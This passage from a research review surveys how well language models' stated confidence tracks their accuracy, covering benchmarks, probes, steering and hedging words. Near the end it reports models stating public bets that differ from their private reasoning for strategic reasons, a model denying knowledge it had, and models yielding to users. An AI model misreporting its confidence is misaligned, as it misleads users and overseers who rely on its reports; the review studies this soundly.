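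That would be high for an item-level correlation, and the mix of questions probably accounts for a good part of it. The volunteer got 92% of the spatial puzzles right, 88% of the calculations, 56% of the word questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone with those success rates who stated 92% on every spatial puzzle, 88% on every calculation and so on would have a correlation of 0.55 without distinguishing between any two questions of the same kind. (The four rates average 66%, which doesn't match the volunteer's reported overall accuracy of 70.5%. With 66%, the volunteer's minimum correlation would be 0.73.)

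Models were also sometimes underconfident on the unknowable questions. The stronger ones tended to state 25% confidence, as the prompt suggested for a guess, but they were right far more often than that. Presumably some options were more plausible than others, and the models favored those without raising their stated confidence.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the 15 models did worse than a "calibrated-random" Brier score of 0.1875, which is what someone gets by guessing among four options and always stating 25%. That comparison is too harsh. A guesser is wrong so predictably that a constant 25% scores fairly well, while a constant forecast for a model that is right 60% or 70% of the time scores worse. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, with a Brier score of 0.191 and an accuracy of 67%. Always stating 67% would have given it 0.220, so its confidence numbers did help.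 Only the three models with an uninformative bound did worse than a constant set at their own accuracy.

### Forecasts of events after training

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) introduced KalshiBench and tested five models on it. The benchmark contains 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. The questions all resolved in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized the outcomes. For each question, the models gave an answer and a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the outcome would be "yes". The prompt told them to be calibrated.

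The models' accuracy was similar, between 64% and 69%, but their calibration varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120, and three others were between 0.28 and 0.30. GPT-5.2, running with extended reasoning, had the worst ECE at 0.395. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse and that only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a constant forecast.

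A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". The published counts suggest this, because GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. Nel's calibration table and error count also support it. In the table, the event happened in only 34% of the cases where GPT-5.2 stated 90% or more. In the separate error count, the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence were wrong only 28% of the time. If those stated confidences had all referred to "yes", about two thirds of the answers would have been wrong.

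The other models, apart from Claude Opus 4.5, show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, answered "no" 204 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only 42 times. These models' calibration errors and Brier scores are therefore unreliable, and so are the conclusions Nel draws from them about reasoning and constant forecasts.

Nel also reports each model's average confidence in the side it favoured, which avoids most of the problem:

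| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Errors above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

All five were still overconfident, by between 4 and 16 points, and all five were wrong too often when they claimed near-certainty.

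Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, with 191 "no" answers and 177 probabilities below 50%, so its calibration table is usable. Across the table's ten bins, the correlation between the stated probability of "yes" and how often "yes" came true is about 0.91. Across the 300 individual events, it is only about 0.33, and it falls to about 0.17 when confidence in the favoured side is compared with whether that side was right. Whether the same 300 forecasts meet a 0.8 target therefore depends on how the correlation is calculated.

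Even with a correlation of 0.91, Claude Opus 4.5 was seriously overconfident at the top of the scale. It gave 20 events a probability of 90% or more, with an average forecast of 95%, but only 70% of them happened.

### Long answers to scientific questions

Short multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but many users want a worked solution. For *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long answers from 12 open-weight models with between 8 and 120 billion parameters. The answers covered only 2,000 questions, 250 from each of eight sets ranging from school arithmetic to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every prompt ten times. On multiple-choice questions, it judged separately whether each option was correct.

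Müller and colleagues then asked the models how likely each answer was to be right. The replies clustered on a few high values. Among models trained to follow instructions without long reasoning, the calibration curves showed no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy. Müller and colleagues report that OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which reason before answering, did slightly better on GPQA and on a set of university-level calculations.

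Agreement among the ten answers tracked accuracy much better, rising with it across model families and question sets. The multiple-choice design may have helped a little, because three of the four options are wrong. A model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time, and its answers can easily agree on options that are obviously wrong. But agreement also tracked accuracy on the arithmetic questions, where the models had to produce a number.

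Müller and colleagues calculated a bin-level correlation for every combination of model and question set, but they published the values as a plot rather than a table. They also gave every non-empty bin the same weight, so when stated confidence clusters on two or three values, a bin with a handful of answers can affect the correlation as much as one with thousands.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the strong positive relation between confidence and accuracy that Michael and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they pooled several models in each curve, so a curve could rise partly because stronger models were both more confident and more accurate. Their prompts also required a probability for every option in most of the multiple-choice tests, a format that improved calibration in earlier work. In LifeEval, the model can also see how hard each question is, while a physics problem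 gives fewer clues about its difficulty.

### The newest models with published correlations

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) is unusual in reporting item-level correlations directly, and for recent models. In July 2026, Lee showed six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked which had come from a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. She deliberately chose a misleading set, in which the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Each model did the task many times, with the answers in different orders and with different introductions.

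| Model | Correlation of confidence with correctness | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.12 | 324 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.02 | 396 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.02 | 309 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.14 | 201 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.21 | 393 |
| GPT-4o | −0.27 | 396 |

Average confidence doesn't show whether a model is more confident when it is right. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw the texts with no introduction, its average confidence was 64% and its accuracy was 63%, but across all the judgments its confidence was unrelated to which ones were right. Under the same conditions, DeepSeek V4 was overconfident, with 88% confidence and 23% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 67% confidence and 94% accuracy.

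These correlations are not reliable as general estimates for the models. Hundreds of judgments about the same three texts are far from independent, as Lee acknowledges, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for the same number of independent judgments. The models' confidence also varied little, with a standard deviation of 5 to 13 points. Even a perfectly calibrated model with so little variation would have reached a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.3 on this task. The negative correlations are still concerning because those models tended to be more confident when they were wrong, at least on texts chosen to mislead them.

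### Accuracy and calibration

More accurate models tend to have lower calibration errors. Across the 15 models in ConfidenceBench, accuracy and ECE have a correlation of about −0.79, or −0.71 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest accuracy and the highest ECE. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize exceptions such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the most accurate model but had a higher ECE than five others. Newer models are also not always better calibrated, since Flash-Lite had a higher ECE than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

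Part of this relationship follows from how ECE is calculated, because ECE depends on accuracy. LifeEval largely removes this problem because nobody can predict an individual's age at death very well, so models differ little in accuracy. The best possible guesses would succeed 57% of the time on average, and nearly every model came within four points of that. Even so, ECE varied about tenfold, from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3.

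### Longer reasoning and calibration

On LifeEval, the five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models averaged an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six they classed as chat models. This is the best evidence that reasoning improves calibration, but it has two weaknesses.

One is memorization. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' replies for signs that they used actual values from the life tables. It found strong evidence in 50% of o3's replies and in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that remembers the table can recall the correct confidence, which it can't do for most questions. But the two Claude Sonnet models in the reasoning group almost never showed strong evidence of memorization. On replies with no sign of it, their ECEs were 0.037 and 0.071, still lower than GPT-4o's 0.084 and DeepSeek-V3's 0.130.

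The other weakness is that the classification may not reflect which models reasoned at length during the test. On the logic puzzles, where long reasoning should help most, the two Claude Sonnet models solved only 42% and 45%, much like the chat models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues classed as a chat model, solved 97%.

A cleaner comparison comes from ConfidenceBench, which ran the same GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort:

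| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to standard improved the Brier score, but raising it from standard to high did not. The differences in ECE are smaller than the variation between runs, so the improvement may have come mostly from better discrimination. These results, from one model on 200 questions, suggest that some reasoning helps but give no sign that more is always better.

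Reasoning models also differ from one another. Müller and colleagues measured confidence from the token probability of the final answer. After reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models still had a useful spread of confidence values, while the gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one option. The models differed more by developer than by size, so training is a plausible cause, although the study could not test this.

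### Observed correlations and the 0.8 target

The next table gives correlations over single answers, the strictest reading of the target. All values except Lee's are calculated from published scores.

| Source and date | Model | Item-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | at least 0.66 |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | at least 0.53 |
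| Nel, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 0.33 with the event, 0.17 with being right |
| Lee, October 2026 | six models | −0.27 to 0.12 |

No model in these results has a correlation above 0.8. Two of the studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its correlation was −0.14 on one set of questions and at least 0.53 on the other.

The results for the other readings are higher, with one clear exception:

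| Comparison | Source and date | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of groups of answers | Nel, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 0.91 |
| Actual probability of success | Michael and colleagues, May 2026 | five reasoning models | 0.94 on average |
| Actual probability of success | Michael and colleagues, May 2026 | six chat models | 0.48 on average |
| Intrinsic confidence | Ghosh and colleagues, 2026 | five small models | 0.086 overall |

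Claude Opus 4.5 meets the bin-level target on KalshiBench. Grouping answers by test instead of by confidence can also produce a high correlation. Across the six tests that Michael and colleagues used, o3's average confidence correlates with its accuracy at about 0.95, even though it was 22 points underconfident on reading passages. The correlation for Claude Sonnet 4 is about 0.46.

The 0.94 on LifeEval meets the target for correlation with a success rate. Memorized life tables can't explain all of it. Even if the other three reasoning models had perfect correlations, the two Claude Sonnet models would have to average about 0.85 to bring the overall average to 0.94. But difficulty varies mostly with the range stated in the question, from one year to 20, so a model can do well just by being more confident about wider ranges. The life tables also remove chance. Going by the reported averages,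 the same confidence numbers would correlate at only around 0.6 with whether individual people died within the range.

For intrinsic confidence, the only figure in the table is far below 0.8, and it comes from small models rather than frontier ones.

None of the studies in these tables tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Older models' results may not carry over to their successors, since results differ even between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, which belong to the same generation.

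## What internal signals and choices reveal about a model's confidence

When a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer, it may have no information that the answer is doubtful, or it may have that information and fail to include it in the number. Better reporting can help only in the second case, where it could raise the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy towards 0.8 without the model learning any new facts. Researchers try to tell the two cases apart by looking inside the model for information that its stated confidence leaves out, and by comparing that confidence with what the model does when it can search, bet or decline to answer.

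### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of which had only been pretrained. After a model answered a question, the researchers used a new prompt to show it the question and its answer, labelled a "proposed answer", and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)" and called it P(True). Because P(True) is a token probability, it counts as intrinsic confidence, even though the prompt asks about correctness.

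The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, word problems, short programs and the missing last word of a passage. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) stayed near 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated. Twenty examples improved calibration but improved discrimination much less. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped more with short answers than with programs and word problems.

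Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict their own success before answering. A model tried each trivia question 30 times, and the researchers trained an extra output on the network to predict the share of attempts that were correct. The table shows, as AUROC, how well that prediction separated questions the largest model usually got right from the rest.

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
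|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A predictor trained only on trivia did well on trivia and arithmetic but poorly on the other three tasks, and it was often badly calibrated on new kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues note that it might have learned which questions are hard for any model, rather than which ones this model can answer. They tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predictor was only slightly better at predicting its own model's success than the other's, so most of the signal was probably general difficulty.

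### How a linear probe works

Many later studies leave the model unchanged and train a probe on its activations. To build one for accuracy, researchers:

1. Give the model a large set of questions and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. Each question yields a list of several thousand numbers, *h*.
2. Have the model answer each question many times, and record the share of right answers, *y*.
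3. Find one weight for each activation, plus a constant *b*, so that the prediction *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … comes close to *y*.
4. Test the prediction on new questions.

A common way to choose the weights, called ridge regression, is to minimize

Σ (*y* − prediction)² + λ Σ *w*²

The second sum penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in its training questions. Researchers choose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, by trying several values on a separate set of questions.

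The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations. The probe's prediction depends only on how far the activations lie along that direction, and it increases with that distance.

### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, Miao and Ungar trained two such probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The accuracy probe predicted the model's success rate over 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that only asked for a solution. The confidence probe predicted the model's stated confidence, using activations from a prompt that told the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem.

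For Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate. On new questions, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in success rates, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.74. These correlations are near the 0.8 target if "actual confidence" means success over repeated attempts. But they come from a probe trained on graded answers, not from the model's stated confidence. The probe also uses activations from before the model answers, so its output would be the same whether the model then answered "Jupiter" or "Saturn".

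To compare the two directions, Miao and Ungar used cosine similarity:

cosine = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Here *u* and *v* are the two lists of weights. Their cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. For comparison, two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative.

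The two probes therefore rely on different features of the activations, but their readings can still be correlated across questions. Height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Likewise, a model may still state more confidence on questions it can answer even if the cosine between the two probe directions is near zero.

The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted average activations (high confidence minus low, and high accuracy minus low), the cosine reached 0.26 with the prompt that asked only for confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt that asked for confidence and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination", but written reasoning can't have caused the change, because that prompt asked for the confidence number first and they recorded the activations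 before the model had written anything. The instruction to solve the problem might have caused it.

### Steering stated confidence towards the accuracy signal

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it writes. Miao and Ungar asked each question under 11 framings, some pushing the model towards high confidence and some towards low. For each question, they subtracted the low-confidence activations from the high-confidence ones, then averaged the differences over questions to get a direction.

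Adding this direction raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. The effect on Qwen2.5-7B was much weaker on questions about common misconceptions, where its average ranged only from 53% to 64%.

They then let the accuracy probe choose the amount of steering for each question. If the probe predicted a 30% success rate, they steered the model until it would state about 30% on average. The calibration errors on mathematics problems, in percentage points, were:

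| Model | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The error fell by a factor of 3 to 11. Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain the information but fail to output it. That is one explanation, but the steering result doesn't establish it, because the probe supplies the number and the steering only makes the model repeat it. A researcher could print the probe's estimate directly, without the model's statement.

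Calibration error is also a weak test here, because rescaling the original confidence on held-out answers might have lowered it just as much. The paper doesn't include that comparison. The average gap on individual questions fell too, from 40 to 9 points for Mistral-7B, but a model that fails most of the problems would also narrow that gap by stating a low number every time.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

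A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to estimate accuracy, but not that the model uses this information when it gives a number for its confidence. The probe might be responding to the topic or the type of problem, which would explain why the predictors that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia did badly on other tasks.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model's stated confidence simply reflects its token probabilities or comes from a separate evaluation of the answer. According to Miao and Ungar's summary, experiments that altered the model's activations favour a separate evaluation, in which the model forms an estimate around the time it finishes its answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked. The estimate contains information beyond the token probabilities.

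That estimate may not be mainly about correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) trained two probes on activations from Gemma 4 31B, taken just after it answered factual multiple-choice questions. The probe that predicted whether the answer was right reached an AUROC of 0.66. The probe that predicted whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer reached 0.94, even though no prompt had yet mentioned withdrawing answers.

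The probe's 0.66 helps distinguish missing knowledge from poor reporting. Combining the model's stated confidence with its token probabilities gave about the same figure, so the probe added almost no information about correctness beyond what the model's outputs showed. Better reporting could therefore have helped only a little on these questions.

Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe did much better. Its readings for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of about 0.91 if both sets were normally distributed. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. A hard mathematics problem often looks hard, while a question about an obscure fact can look like one the model can answer. Poor reporting is therefore a plausible explanation for inaccurate stated confidence when a question looks hard, but missing knowledge is a better explanation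 for rare facts.

### The discriminative gap

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that newer models make fewer factual errors mostly because they have learned more facts, not because they have become better at distinguishing their correct answers from their errors. They call the shortfall in this ability the discriminative gap, and conjecture that no model can close it completely.

They estimate that cutting errors from 25% to 5% means losing 52% of the correct answers, based on a simulated signal with an AUROC of 0.71. That is near the bottom of the range they found in published work on factual questions, roughly 0.70 to 0.85. At 0.85, the loss falls to about 28%. It drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they say no published method reaches on questions that depend on knowledge.

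AUROC also limits the item-level correlation. Take a calibrated signal with accuracy *m*, pick two answers at random, and let *d* be the difference between their confidence values, ignoring its sign. Then

2 × AUROC − 1 = average of *d* / (2*m*(1 − *m*))

*r*² = average of *d*² / (2*m*(1 − *m*))

Since *d* lies between 0 and 1, *d*² is never larger than *d*, which gives

*r*² ≤ 2 × AUROC − 1

A correlation of 0.8 therefore requires an AUROC of at least 0.82. Miscalibration doesn't relax this limit as long as accuracy rises with confidence.

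The correlation could reach the limit only if the signal gave every answer either 0% or 100%, so in practice it will be well below that. The next table adds a more typical case, in which a model is right 75% of the time and the underlying scores for right and wrong answers follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Correct answers withheld to reach 5% errors | Typical item-level correlation | Upper limit |
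|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Yona and colleagues used slightly different curves in their simulation, which give 0.36 instead of 0.33. With bell curves, a model needs an AUROC of about 0.96 to reach a correlation of 0.8. So on factual questions like those in the published work, even a model that reported its best internal signal perfectly would probably fall short of the item-level target.

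This limit doesn't apply to every test, since a mix of easy and hopeless questions raises both AUROC and correlation. Better methods may also find more information than current ones. Yona and colleagues discuss the possibility that models contain a general representation of truth that probes have yet to extract, but they doubt that it covers rare facts, because probes trained to detect truth tend to work poorly on new kinds of question. Kumaran's results fit that doubt, though a probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

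### Standing behind an answer

A model's choices are another way to check its stated confidence. If its stated confidence in an answer is 20% and it does not look up the answer when it could do so without penalty, either the stated confidence or the decision is wrong.

Kumaran tested eight models, four of which reasoned at length before answering. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing that a choice would follow. It then saw its own answer again and decided whether to send it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

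Part of the difference could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withdraws every answer below 60% confidence and keeps the rest. Its confidence then predicts its decisions perfectly but can't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers given at 90% confidence are wrong.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain, in the four models that didn't reason at length. What remained still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence includes a readiness to stand by an answer that is largely unrelated to whether the answer is right. The test depends on token probabilities measuring the evidence for an answer well. They do this less well in models that reason first, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than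 token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence also made it withdraw more answers. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence in the model's activations, removed the part it shared with token probabilities, and pushed the activations along what remained.

### Betting, searching and answering a challenge

Other experiments found much less agreement between confidence and choices. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three situations.

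In the first, a model estimated the probability of a future event, then bet on it at a prediction market's odds. Suppose its estimate is 60% and the market's odds imply 70%. "Yes" is overpriced, so the model should bet on "no", even though its estimate is above 50%. No model made the bet its own estimate implied more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases.

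A likely explanation for bets on the wrong side is that models back the outcome they expect, whatever the price. They might also have revised their estimates after seeing the market price, but moving from 60% part of the way towards a price of 70% would still favour "no". Pal and colleagues had checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin at unfair odds, but that check couldn't reveal this mistake because neither outcome of a fair coin is more likely.

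In the second experiment, models answered trivia questions and stated their confidence. In a separate conversation, they got the same questions with a search tool that would give "reliably correct answers", to use only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues set no threshold for being unsure and only tested whether searches became rarer as confidence rose. For most models they did, but only moderately. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to searching in Mistral's model, as were token probabilities in Llama 3.1 8B. Some models failed to search even when their confidence was near zero.

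In the third, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should give up its doubtful answers more readily than its confident ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came closest to this, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open-weight ones. Pal and colleagues measured confidence here from token probabilities and repeated answers, so this result concerns intrinsic rather than stated confidence. A model might also change its answer because training has made it tend to agree with users.

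Better-calibrated models didn't reliably make more consistent choices. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments. With only seven models, a single correlation would have to be near 0.8 to be clearly different from zero, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used a simpler choice. A right answer earned one point, declining to answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost *k* points. With confidence *c*, answering is worthwhile if

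*c* − *k*(1 − *c*) ≥ 0, or *c* ≥ *k*/(1 + *k*)

The model should therefore answer if its confidence is at least 50% when the penalty is 1, 91% when the penalty is 10, and 99% when the penalty is 100.

The prompts for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, stated the penalty for a wrong answer. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, but at penalties of 10 or more, it made the best choice for its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

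Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either. A good forecaster's confidence wouldn't change, because the penalty affects how sure someone should be before answering without affecting how likely the answer is to be right. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count this as a failure to take the penalty into account.

They also replaced the models' choices about whether to answer with the choices that followed from the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model then lost fewer points. GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' confidence is useful but that the models don't use it. But all ten scores were still below zero, and a model that declined every question would have scored zero. On a test this hard, most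 of the gain could come from answering fewer questions.

### False reports or poor decisions

A choice reveals a belief only if the chooser understands the stakes and acts on them. A model that answers every question when a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100 behaves as if it were at least 99% sure of each answer. But it also answers every question when the penalty is 0.1, where 9% confidence would be enough. Its choices therefore carry almost no information about its confidence, and they can't show that its stated confidence is false. Poor decision-making is the simpler explanation for the mismatch between the two, although Wang and colleagues accept that a model's internal confidence might fit its choices better than its stated confidence does.

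Betting odds have a similar problem. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o offered odds of 1:1 on its own answers 81% of the time when a short prompt asked for fair odds. Those odds imply 50% confidence in those answers, but the model more likely misunderstood the question.

Some inconsistencies do point to a problem with the model's self-report. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but denied knowing the answer when the prompt began by asking whether it did. No stakes or odds were involved, so poor decision-making can't explain the denial.

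The best evidence that models sometimes state a number other than their own estimate comes from debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models wrote private reasoning before placing public bets on winning. Only 40 to 50% of the private reasoning contained a number, and in about 20% of those cases the number differed from the public bet. Some models wrote that they were choosing the bet for strategic reasons. Debates reward looking confident, so these results may not apply to ordinary questions, which don't.

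Kumaran's results suggest that stated confidence is related to behaviour. It predicted fairly well whether a model would stand by an answer when there were no odds or penalties to work out. The failures are clearest when a model has to combine its confidence with a price or a penalty, so much of the inconsistency probably comes from that step. Consistency is of little help to a user, though, because a model can consistently stand by wrong answers.

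## Why hedging words often do not match accuracy

Suppose a user asks who directed an obscure film, and the model replies, "It was probably Ida Holm." Asked 20 more times, the model names Holm in 12 replies, so its intrinsic confidence is 60%. The user takes "probably" to mean 70%. On questions where this model's intrinsic confidence is 60%, it is right only 45% of the time, so the user ends up 25 points too confident. Ten of those points come from the word and 15 from the model's own overconfidence:

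reader's probability − accuracy

= (reader's probability − intrinsic confidence) + (intrinsic confidence − accuracy)

The first bracket is the gap in faithfulness, and the second is the gap in the calibration of intrinsic confidence. The two gaps can cancel. If the model had written "possibly" and the user had taken that to mean 45%, the hedge would have been unfaithful, but the user's estimate would have matched the accuracy. The faithfulness gap can come from the model's choice of word or from the reader's interpretation of it.

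### Turning a hedge into a number

Measuring any of these gaps requires assigning a number to words like "probably". The oldest method is to ask people, as Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider did in a 2023 survey of common phrases. A newer method uses a language model as a judge to score how decisive a sentence sounds. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) compared the two methods on 16 phrases, using 110 sentences for each. The table shows half of the phrases.

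| Phrase | Median human rating | Middle half of ratings | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% | 93% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80–95% | 90% |
| We believe | 75% | 65–85% | 75% |
| Likely | 70% | 65–75% | 71% |
| Probably | 70% | 60–75% | 68% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 55% |
| Probably not | 25% | 15–30% | 33% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% | 20% |

The judge was never more than 8 points from the human median, but it is much less dependable on single sentences. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) inserted hedges into 300 model answers and compared a judge's score for each answer with the average human rating of its hedge. The correlation was 0.67, but it was only 0.21 with the judging prompt from the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues that introduced the faithfulness score. Faithfulness scores from before 2025 may therefore contain a lot of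 noise from the judge.

Both methods give each phrase a single number, although half the people in the survey put "we believe" below 65% or above 85%. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, argue that a single number is too simple for two reasons. One person may use a phrase for a range, such as 80 to 100% for "high confidence", and different people may have different ranges in mind. They represent each phrase as a distribution of probabilities instead, using beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, α and β. If survey answers for a phrase have mean μ and variance *v*, the fitted curve has

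α + β = μ(1 − μ)/*v* − 1 and α = μ(α + β)

Suppose "likely" means 65% to Ana and 85% to Ben. The mean is 0.75 and the variance is 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A beta distribution with this mean and variance has α + β = 17.75, with α about 13.3 and β about 4.4, and it peaks a little above 75%.

Suppose a model marks 100 answers "likely" and 75 of them are right. Ana, who reads "likely" as 65%, finds the model underconfident by 10 points, and Ben, who reads it as 85%, finds it overconfident by 10. If a researcher gives "likely" its average value of 75%, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though neither reader finds the model calibrated. If the researcher instead uses a distribution, each answer counts partly at every probability the word might mean. With half the weight at 65% and half at 85%, accuracy is 75% at both, so the ECE is 0.10. The smooth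 beta curve gives about 0.08. If Ana and Ben look up every claim they think has less than an 80% chance of being right, Ana looks up all 100 answers, while Ben looks up none and accepts 25 errors.

Disagreement between readers also affects the 0.8 target. Suppose the average readings of a model's hedges have a standard deviation of 20 points across its answers and a correlation of 0.8 with correctness. If readers differ from those averages by another 10 points, in ways unrelated to correctness, the correlation over all pairs of reader and answer is

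0.8 × √(0.04/(0.04 + 0.01)) ≈ 0.72

The correlation between confidence and accuracy could still be 0.8 for a single reader who reads every hedge 10 points too high. A hedging model could therefore reach the threshold for each reader separately but miss it when all their readings are pooled.

### Words compared with numbers

Hedges are sometimes at least as well calibrated as stated percentages. Wang and colleagues had three models from 2024 answer science questions (SciQ) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The models expressed their confidence as either a probability or one of 12 phrases. The table shows the ECE for each format, with each phrase converted to the mean of its probability distribution.

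| Model | SciQ, number | SciQ, phrase | TruthfulQA, number | TruthfulQA, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Phrases did better in all six comparisons. But GPT-4o wrote both the phrases and the distributions that gave them their values, and these distributions worked better than those from a survey of people. Someone reading the answers has only the human sense of each phrase, so she may not get the advantage shown in the table.

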